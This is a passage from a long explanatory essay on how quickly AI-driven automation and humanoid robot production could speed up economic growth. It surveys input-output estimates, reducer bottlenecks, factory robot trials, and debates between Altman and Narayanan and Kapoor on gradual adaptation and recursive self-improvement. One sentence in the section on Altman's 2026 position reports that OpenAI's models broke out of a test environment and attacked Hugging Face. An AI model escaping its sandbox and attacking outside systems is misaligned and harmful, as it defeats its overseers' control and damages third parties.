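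Smaller machines might be able to copy themselves faster. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer describes a similar calculation for a machine shop that copies itself. Shrinking everything to a fifth of its size gave the largest single gain and helped cut the doubling time from about a year to about five weeks. The engineer adds that some processes, such as heating things in ovens, don't speed up in the same way.

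### An estimate from input-output tables

Davidson and Hadshar's first method treats manufacturing as one factory and leaves out the mines, power stations and builders it depends on. Binder includes them by using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. This analysis uses tables that record what every industry buys from every other. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a few percentage points.

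A single industry with invented numbers can illustrate the principle. Suppose that producing $1.00 of output a year uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 60 cents' worth of machines and buildings. A tenth of this capital, or 6 cents' worth, wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, the rest of the output becomes new capital:

growth rate = (1.00 − 0.50 − 0.06) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.73 per year

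The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.73, or about 11 months. The formula has no term for workers because it assumes that labour is free.

Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries at once, using tables from 2017. The calculation uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to find the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, compared with 4.7 per cent in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent.

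Robots and computers then replace the workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, and a server with eight GPUs does the thinking of about 130 people. The server figure depends on an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

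| Assumption added | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to start producing, and new buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy doubles only every few decades because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because more factories would be of little use without more workers. Binder assumes no new technology and finds similar results for other countries, from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

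According to the article, robots and computing could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly. The effect is larger in the series, where this cost increase raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years if factories run day and night.

However, cheaper robots alone would shorten the doubling time only slightly. Even if robots and computing were free, it would fall only from about 10.5 months to 9.8, because most of the capital consists of other machines and buildings. For the growth rate to double, as in the experience-curve calculation, lathes, power stations and construction would also have to become cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar mention this as a major uncertainty.

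Davidson and Hadshar's estimate and Binder's are both about one year, but they aren't independent. Both rely on the same government data, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting that they compare capital with value added.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also models the shift towards making machines. It measures the size of the economy by its energy production, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. If half of all output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to start producing, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

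Binder acknowledges that the model assumes a mature automated economy from the start. In practice, investors might hesitate and the first robot builders would still be learning. But companies may already have automated a good deal before AI can do everything, which would save time.

After the change, growth could be faster than in the table. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and cheap labour would make some old methods worth using again. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but far less machinery for each tonne of steel. Binder estimates these savings could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is confident about the savings on offices but much less confident about how cheaply factories could build machines that only have to last a few years.

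### Whether dollars can stand in for parts

Input-output tables record dollars, not physical quantities such as motors or tonnes of steel. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to track those quantities closely, which holds as long as each industry keeps making roughly the same things. But in the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is now, and the industry would probably make a different mix of machines. Prices would change too, so Binder concedes that nobody should take the shares too literally. He measures growth in physical output rather than GDP because falling prices would make GDP misleading.

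The table can also hide a shortage because it averages across each industry. If an industry makes both ordinary chips and the most advanced ones, the table shows its typical cost of expansion, even if the machines for the advanced chips take years longer to build. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might therefore hold back the whole economy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that companies could make up for long delivery times by expanding production earlier. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a larger industry in the tables might conceal such a bottleneck. This matters a great deal for the chip production loop, because an economy could double its output of steel and concrete every year without doubling its supply of AI accelerators.

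### Minerals and energy

Most metals, including iron and aluminium, are plentiful enough, but copper production is harder to expand. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Doubling the world's capital would require about as much copper as people have ever mined, and each tonne would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment. A tenfold expansion would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though an aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current. Binder calculates that poorer ores would lengthen a doubling time of 10.5 months by less than two weeks.

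Oil is the exception, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and Binder estimates that the rest could not support an economy five times today's size. Switching to electricity would allow growth to continue, but more slowly. At the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

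Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or mined more efficiently. This record is encouraging, but it comes from economies that took decades to double in size. If output doubled every year, industries would have to replace oil within two years, while output quadrupled.

### What full automation assumes

Both estimates start from the point when machines can already do all the work of making machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many economic models and conclude that growth would then rise dramatically. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics.

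Binder also considers the case where people still have to do one task in 20. Of every 100 workers, five do this task at the start. As robots take over everything else, the other 95 can join them, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. If production doubles every year, this leaves more than four years to automate the last task. The argument works if almost anyone can learn the task. But if it requires a fab engineer's experience, former drivers and machinists can't quickly take it on.

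Other economists expect the remaining tasks to matter much more. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which the slowest-improving tasks limit total output. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation.

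Physical work may be the main bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years, but physical tasks need far more computing power, so people keep doing them for decades. People's share of total income falls to zero only by year 100. Binder expects a much shorter gap. He argues that an AI system capable of every remote job could also control a robot, since people already operate machines remotely to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery.

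## What limits robot production today

The doubling times above assume robots that can do every manual job. Nobody sells such a robot yet, and the industry that would have to mass-produce it is small. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They examine how quickly people could make more in ordinary factories if robots suddenly became much more useful.

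### Robots made in 2025

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would double 12 times by 2031:

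16,000 × 2^12 ≈ 66 million a year

The study's own figure is about 75 million, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend behind it, for two reasons. The trend starts from a tiny base, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing, and universities and advertisers won't buy millions of robots at any price.

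The trend still matters, because few products grow this fast even at an early stage. It also seems to have continued into 2026, at least at UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* reports that UBTech's humanoid sales rose by 268 per cent in the first half of the year. That is a 3.7-fold increase, close to the fourfold increase that doubling every six months would give.

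Denain and Rivière consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90 per cent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

The eight-year doubling time for robot arms may be too pessimistic. Chinese factories made 635,000 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, almost 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to official statistics cited by Rzeczpospolita. At that rate, output would double in 2.7 years. But those seven months of Chinese output exceed the study's figure for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese statistics probably use a broader definition of an industrial robot than the study does.

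### How long a robot factory takes to build

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière conclude that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. The Chinese figure matters more at present because China makes over 80 per cent of the world's humanoids (Mint, *Nvidia has a robot partner. It isn’t Tesla*, 2026).

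Western companies can save time by converting a car plant. Ford switched its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric cars in eight to ten months. Tesla has stopped making its Model S and Model X, and is turning the part of its Fremont, California, factory that made them into a production line for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

To estimate how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, which belongs to the American robot maker Agility. It has about 6,500 square metres of floor space and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it will reach 60 per cent of this:

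6,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 0.9 humanoids per square metre per year

Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 11 million square metres of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people and running them 40,000 to 120,000, not counting workers at parts suppliers. These numbers are modest for a large industry, but they are based on RoboFab's target output, and it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. UBTech's newest plant has a planned capacity of about 0.7 humanoids per square metre, which is reasonably close to the output assumed here but also unproven.

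### Why reducers are the scarcest part

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors turn fast but with little turning force, or torque, whereas a robot's knee has to turn slowly with high torque. Suppose a motor makes 3,000 turns a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres. With a 100-to-1 reducer, the motor can move the joint at 30 turns a minute with almost 50 newton-metres, enough to hold about 10 kilograms at the end of a half-metre arm.

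Humanoids typically contain 20 to 40 reducers. The table shows how many humanoids could be built from the world's present output, using the fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière take as their example. The count of 12 strain wave gears per robot follows from their other figures.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | Made per year | Number in each humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
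| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three types of reducer, so the limit is 500,000 robots a year. The practical limit is lower, because makers of other machines will keep buying the same reducers.

Better hands could lower it further. The current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that designs like this could triple the number of reducers in a robot. That would mean 66 instead of 22. If the extra 44 were all strain wave gears, each robot would contain 56 of them, and the limit would fall to

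12 million ÷ 56 ≈ 214,000 humanoids a year

Existing suppliers may also be unable to make enough of the very small gears used in robotic fingers. But a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse can work without fingered hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. At that point, other parts would start to limit production. Today's supply of torque sensors and of the precise encoders that measure joint angles would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

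The supply of reducers would therefore allow manufacturers to make about 30 times as many humanoids as they did in 2025. The main limit today is that few customers have useful work for the robots. Companies are spending heavily to change this. Figure, an American humanoid maker, has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training its AI models, with up to 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Infobae's *Figure y Nscale invierten 3.500 millones de dólares en 100.000 GPUs NVIDIA* (2026). Installation will begin in the second half of 2027.

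### What a sudden surge in demand could do

If such efforts succeed, demand could rise far faster than factories can increase output. Denain and Rivière look at earlier surges in production, mostly in wartime, to see how factories might respond. The first two columns of figures show how many times larger output became each year, before and during the surge. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

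| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Drones steered by onboard camera, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
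| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

The study uses accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out synthetic rubber at one end and drones at the other. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. With the lower acceleration it would grow

2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2-fold

a year, and with the higher one 5.1-fold. The doubling time would fall to between five and seven months, close to the study's own range of five to eight.

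Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robot production could grow. Demand for a robot that can replace a manual worker might be far larger than demand for tanks, and would probably last longer. But a government at war can order car companies to make something else. Even with that power and plenty of money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

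Denain and Rivière apply these accelerations to an imagined surge at the end of 2027. They assume that by then factories make humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year and that output doubles every nine months, or grows 2.52-fold a year. After three more years, the yearly rate would be between

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)^3 ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)^3 ≈ 34 million

which they round to 10 to 30 million. Their second estimate is lower because it allows for the time that factories and reducers take. New plants would not be ready for much of 2028, which leaves about two years of full production. A 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output, which they consider plausible in a surge, would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The table gives their combined judgement for the end of 2030.

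| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The first figure for humanoids is conservative. If production keeps doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 without any surge. But growth could slow before then, so the surge might matter more than this comparison suggests.

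The study leaves out robots that build robots, and assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten these timelines by assembling other robots, building factories and producing training data, but only after the first few waves of production. Until then there are too few capable robots to make much difference.

### What robots do in factories in late 2026

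For decades, robot arms have welded and assembled products, including parts of other robots. Robots that move on legs or wheels and use AI models to adapt are only starting to do factory work. Companies often announce such robots long before they use them, so the table separates regular use from trials.

| Site | What the robots do | Number of robots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou, China | Load, sort and carry parts for new robots | Not published | In use |
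| Foxconn, Texas | Work in AI server plants, without published details | More than 10 | In internal use |
| Nvidia and Foxconn, server test trays | Fit power bars and plug in cables | Not published | Trial |
| BMW, Spartanburg, South Carolina | Put parts in order for car assembly | Not published | In use |
| LG, Clarksville, Tennessee | Carry washing machine tops and load pumps | Not published | First test completed |

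UBTech advertises its Liuzhou plant, which opened on 12 September 2026, with the phrase "robots build robots". Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish. The company's wheeled Cruzr robots bring parts to the workstations, while special-purpose machines, robot arms and people do most of the precision assembly. The plant is therefore a partly closed loop. *Роботы делают роботов* (Mixnews, 2026) notes that UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its own robots do.

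UBTech says the plant can make over 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes. Both figures are design targets, not measured output. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant would make 48 in an eight-hour shift and 12,000 in 250 working days, so the target seems to assume a single shift. The plant could make more by running day and night, if it had the parts and the customers.

The best published measurements come from AI servers. Instrumental, which sells software to manufacturers, describes their assembly as "largely manual", with more than 30 trays in each rack and hundreds of connectors. Nvidia and Foxconn, which builds many of Nvidia's servers, have tried to automate two steps in assembling the test trays that engineers use to check Nvidia's GB300 computers before delivery. In one, a robot lifts a busbar, a metal bar that distributes power, into place and screws it down at 16 points.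 In the other, it plugs in four cables. *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the companies' own results.

| Step | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the busbar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 s | 124 s |
| Plugging in four cables | 90–95% | Not reported | About 160 s (40 s each) | 72 s |

Nvidia acknowledges that the system isn't ready for widespread use, partly because the two robot arms have trouble coordinating when they plug in cables. A server has many connections, so even high success rates can leave many trays with faults. If a tray has 100 connectors and a robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, fewer than one tray in 100 will have no faults. At 99.5 per cent, 61 per cent of trays will have no faults. Both figures assume that the robot doesn't notice its mistakes and try again.

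World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* reports that the robots take up to twice as long as a skilled worker. A slower robot can still be worthwhile if it works nights. The article also mentions a "100 per cent automated" line for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, but gives no measurements. The newer racks may be easier to assemble, or the phrase may cover only part of the work.

Foxconn's plants in Houston, Texas, show how long it can take to put robots to work after announcing them. Reuters journalist Lee reported in October 2025 that Foxconn would use humanoids there to help make Nvidia's servers. The two companies had earlier discussed starting in the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026, the startup Skild AI announced that its AI model would control robots on the Houston assembly lines. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports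 that the companies called this an early commercial deployment but gave no output figures. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston alone, but by the end of October it had put just over ten humanoids to work across its Texas sites, a manager told Reuters (*Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble*, 2026).

None of the robots in the table works in a chip factory. These factories already move wafers between machines automatically, so a humanoid would be less useful there than in a server plant.

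The longest record comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, where Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, spent about ten months in 2025 placing metal parts for welding. BMW says the robot helped to make over 30,000 cars, but this is the number of cars that contain parts it placed and doesn't measure the labour it saved. Figure 03 has since started a different job there, putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

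LG is still at the trial stage in Tennessee, but it also wants to supply other robot makers. Observer's *LG Chairman Koo Kwang-mo Takes His Nvidia Robotics Deal to Tennessee* (2026) reports that LG plans to sell actuators abroad from 2027. In November 2026, LG and three other Korean companies agreed on a standard way to describe actuators, so that engineers can compare competing products and see how they connect. This could make it easier to switch suppliers when one runs short, but relieving the shortage of reducers would still require making more of them.

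## The case that societies can adapt step by step

If the hardware loops speed up, people outside the companies that run them will have to learn other jobs, rewrite laws and reorganise their firms. The gradual-adaptation view holds that they can do this step by step. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects very fast change but thinks people will get used to it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even very capable AI will need decades to transform the economy. Slow change so far supports their view, but it doesn't test Altman's claim that people could cope with fast change.

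### Fast change that feels manageable

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already started. A singularity usually means the point when machines overtake human intelligence and technology advances too fast for anyone to predict. Altman expects several loops to drive it. AI already helps people develop AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and it might help them discover new kinds of computing hardware. The money AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots could add another loop, in which people make the first million humanoids in the ordinary way, and these then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

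Altman gives no date for the millionth humanoid, but at the growth rate Denain and Rivière assume before any surge in demand, it would appear in 2029.

Once machines build the data centres, Altman expects the cost of AI to fall towards the cost of its electricity. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would buy enough electricity for

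1 ÷ (0.00034 × 0.10) ≈ 29,000 queries

Altman thinks people will cope with these changes because they get used to new things quickly. Soon after marvelling that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to get rich so fast that it can seriously consider policies it couldn't before. He also expects people to find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution, partly because people care about each other and not very much about machines.

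He compares progress to an exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, in five years it will be 32 times as capable as it is now, and five years ago it was about 3 per cent as capable. These ratios are the same in every year, so no single year feels like a break with the past.

This comparison holds only if growth is steady, but Altman also expects progress to keep accelerating. In the growth model with returns to research of 1.5 and no delays, chip efficiency doubles in the first two years and grows tenfold between years six and eight. Someone who spent two years learning a trade would face much more change in the later period. If new chips arrive only every two years, however, efficiency grows 2.3-fold between years six and eight, so manufacturing delays could do a lot to keep the change manageable.

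Altman attaches conditions to his forecast. Developers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He trusts society to learn from the remaining mistakes.

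### What people may be unable to adapt to

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that people cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need to live, and cannot learn to compete with something far more capable than they are. Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz considers this a weak standard for continuity, since people also did these things in 1000 BCE.

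Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with the industrial revolution for a similar reason. Workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to work the machines couldn't do. If AI is better at everything, it will be better at the new jobs too, except where customers insist on a human. His example is chess, where a person and a program together could beat the best programs until the person no longer added anything. Altman's point about people caring for each other partly answers this, but he doesn't estimate how many people such work could employ.

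This objection applies fully only when AI and robots can do nearly all work, and change could still seem gentle in the years before that. The table starts with Altman's first million robots and assumes, as Davidson and Hadshar do, that one robot does the work of six people. It compares the result with a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. In the last column, the first doubling takes a year, and later ones are shorter because costs halve with every three doublings of production.

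| Robots | Work they can do, in people | Share of the workforce | Time at one doubling a year | Time if doublings get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 million | 0.2% | Start | Start |
| 32 million | 192 million | 5% | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 512 million | 3.1 billion | 85% | 9 years | 4.2 years |

New jobs and retraining might well absorb the first five doublings. The next four change almost everything, and they take only 11 months if costs keep falling. The table isn't a forecast of unemployment, because people would want more work done as it became cheaper. But it suggests that coping with the early steps is weak evidence that people will cope with the later ones.

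Mowshowitz also objects that Altman leaves the hardest questions to "society". Altman wants AI to follow what people collectively want and also to give each user a lot of freedom. These aims can conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority when they do. Altman says the world should start discussing this soon, but he doesn't propose an answer.

### Altman's position in 2026

Altman's language became more dramatic in July 2026, just after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He still expected the result to be hugely positive. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed that the singularity had arrived, because the models were pursuing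 a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman's claim is hard to test because, in his gradual version of the singularity, almost any new ability can count as another sign of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In his reply on 12 September, Sam Altman accepted that AI companies should limit their own speed: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026).

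In a longer statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said he wants to avoid both losing control of the future to AI and concentrating extraordinary power in a few hands. He explained that pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. For example, OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of this.

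Altman has not withdrawn his forecast that people can adapt. But *The Gentle Singularity* ended with the wish that AI would grow "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully", and by September he thought companies would have to slow down so that safety could keep up. Slower development would also give everyone else more time to adjust.

### Why the effects of AI could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor published their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI may transform cognitive work as earlier technologies transformed physical work. He expects this to take decades because much has to happen between a gain in AI's abilities and an effect on the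 economy.

The theory has three stages. With electricity, scientists discovered the principles of electromagnetism (invention). Engineers then developed appliances (innovation), and people and firms gradually started to use them (diffusion). For AI, *AI as Normal Technology* splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations change. The table follows the software example in Narayanan's presentation of the same title.

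| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (invention) | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products (innovation) | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Turning an able model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption (diffusion) | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
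| Adaptation (diffusion) | Software made for each person or team | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

A model can be very capable and still make an unreliable product. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) considers an agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can give it those and keep the rest for people, but if it may fail at any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Factory robots have a similar problem, as the trials with Nvidia's server trays showed.

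Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. Narayanan argues that AI can't learn much more from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This would apply strongly to robots, since a robot that nobody uses collects no data from real work.

Adaptation takes longest because it changes the work around the tool. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone will test, maintain and take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, a team could work 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts may be growing, which would reduce the gain. He also thinks adaptation has barely begun, even among programmers, who took up AI early.

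### How factories changed to electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as their model case. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, whether or not that suited the work. When electricity arrived, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and left the rest of the factory much as it was, which brought little benefit.

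The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. From the mid-1890s until about 1920, many factories used group drive, in which one electric motor turned a shaft for several machines. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of economic research, Buteau explains that adding electrical equipment to a steam-powered plant raised its capital costs, so a business could at first look less productive. Factory electrification took about 40 years to reach 50 per cent. Productivity growth across the economy accelerated only after that, in the 1920s.

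The larger gains came when owners reorganised their factories. With a motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments passed new labour laws. A humanoid robot that carries parts around a factory designed for people may resemble the early electric motors, because it fits into the old layout without using the technology's full potential.

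Steam power took a long time to affect the whole economy too. The IMF (2025), in an article on industrial revolutions, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains in Britain came only after 1830. At first, industries that used steam were too small to matter much. If such industries make up 2 per cent of an economy and their productivity rises by 10 per cent in a year, they add only

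0.02 × 10% = 0.2%

to productivity overall. A fast-growing robot industry would also have little effect on national statistics in its early years.

One historical case can't establish how long AI will take to transform the economy. Krugman considers electrification a good comparison, but would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radically new technology, and to the productivity boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. These cases weaken the argument that a major invention leads to a boom 40 years later, but neither suggests that one transforms an economy within months.

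### Self-improvement as a possible exception

The history of electrification can't show what happens when a technology speeds up its own development, because electric motors did not design better electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improvement in their original essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the AI system. For example, a better algorithm does not shorten a court case or make a hospital change its procedures. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

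Narayanan emphasized the exception more in his July 2026 keynote. He defended the theory as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a program tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that work, as automatic tuning software has done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI systems.

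Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, such as in making AI faster and more efficient. He is much more doubtful about creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. By this standard, circuit design is a promising field for self-improvement, because software can check and score each attempt. Manufacturing research is more like clinical trials, another of his examples, which often take 10 to 15 years however quickly the drug is discovered.

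In September 2026, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on the growing share of its research that AI completes. He argued that handing a task to AI doesn't necessarily automate the whole process around it, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify exactly, while people do the harder-to-define work between tasks. This would slow the process down but keep people in control. Full self-improvement in a closed loop could change that, so he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

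Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. He found much of the evidence in May 2026 consistent with AI being a normal technology. Economic growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he notes that cars never turned themselves into a far more powerful technology.

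### A loop with only a few companies in it

A hardware loop could speed up before most people have adopted AI. It involves AI developers, chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers, and their progress on the next round of hardware depends little on whether a school or a law firm has changed its habits. This is the main objection to relying on slow diffusion, which describes how a finished technology reaches its users rather than how the technology develops.

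*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a possible software case in which AI research accelerates dramatically, at least at first, without most of the public or policymakers noticing. Commentators could then see only modest changes in daily life and conclude that automated research had fallen short of expectations.

There is some evidence that AI developers are moving faster than the wider economy. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers produced eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and warned that full self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, discusses a newer study by METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic. The study found that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models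 about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The two figures cover different periods, but an eightfold increase in code alongside a doubling in the pace of progress would fit Narayanan's argument that writing code is not the main bottleneck. Critics of the METR study also pointed out that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The study is therefore stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

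Defenders of the gradual view can reply that the companies in the loop also depend on slow institutions. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural and don't disappear when model development speeds up. In hardware, they include construction permits, electricity connections and the caution of chipmakers, who can lose months of output if a new process fails. New technology can spread slowly even within the loop, as with TSMC's plan to wait until 2030 to adopt ASML's newest lithography technology.

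The strength of this reply depends on the loop.

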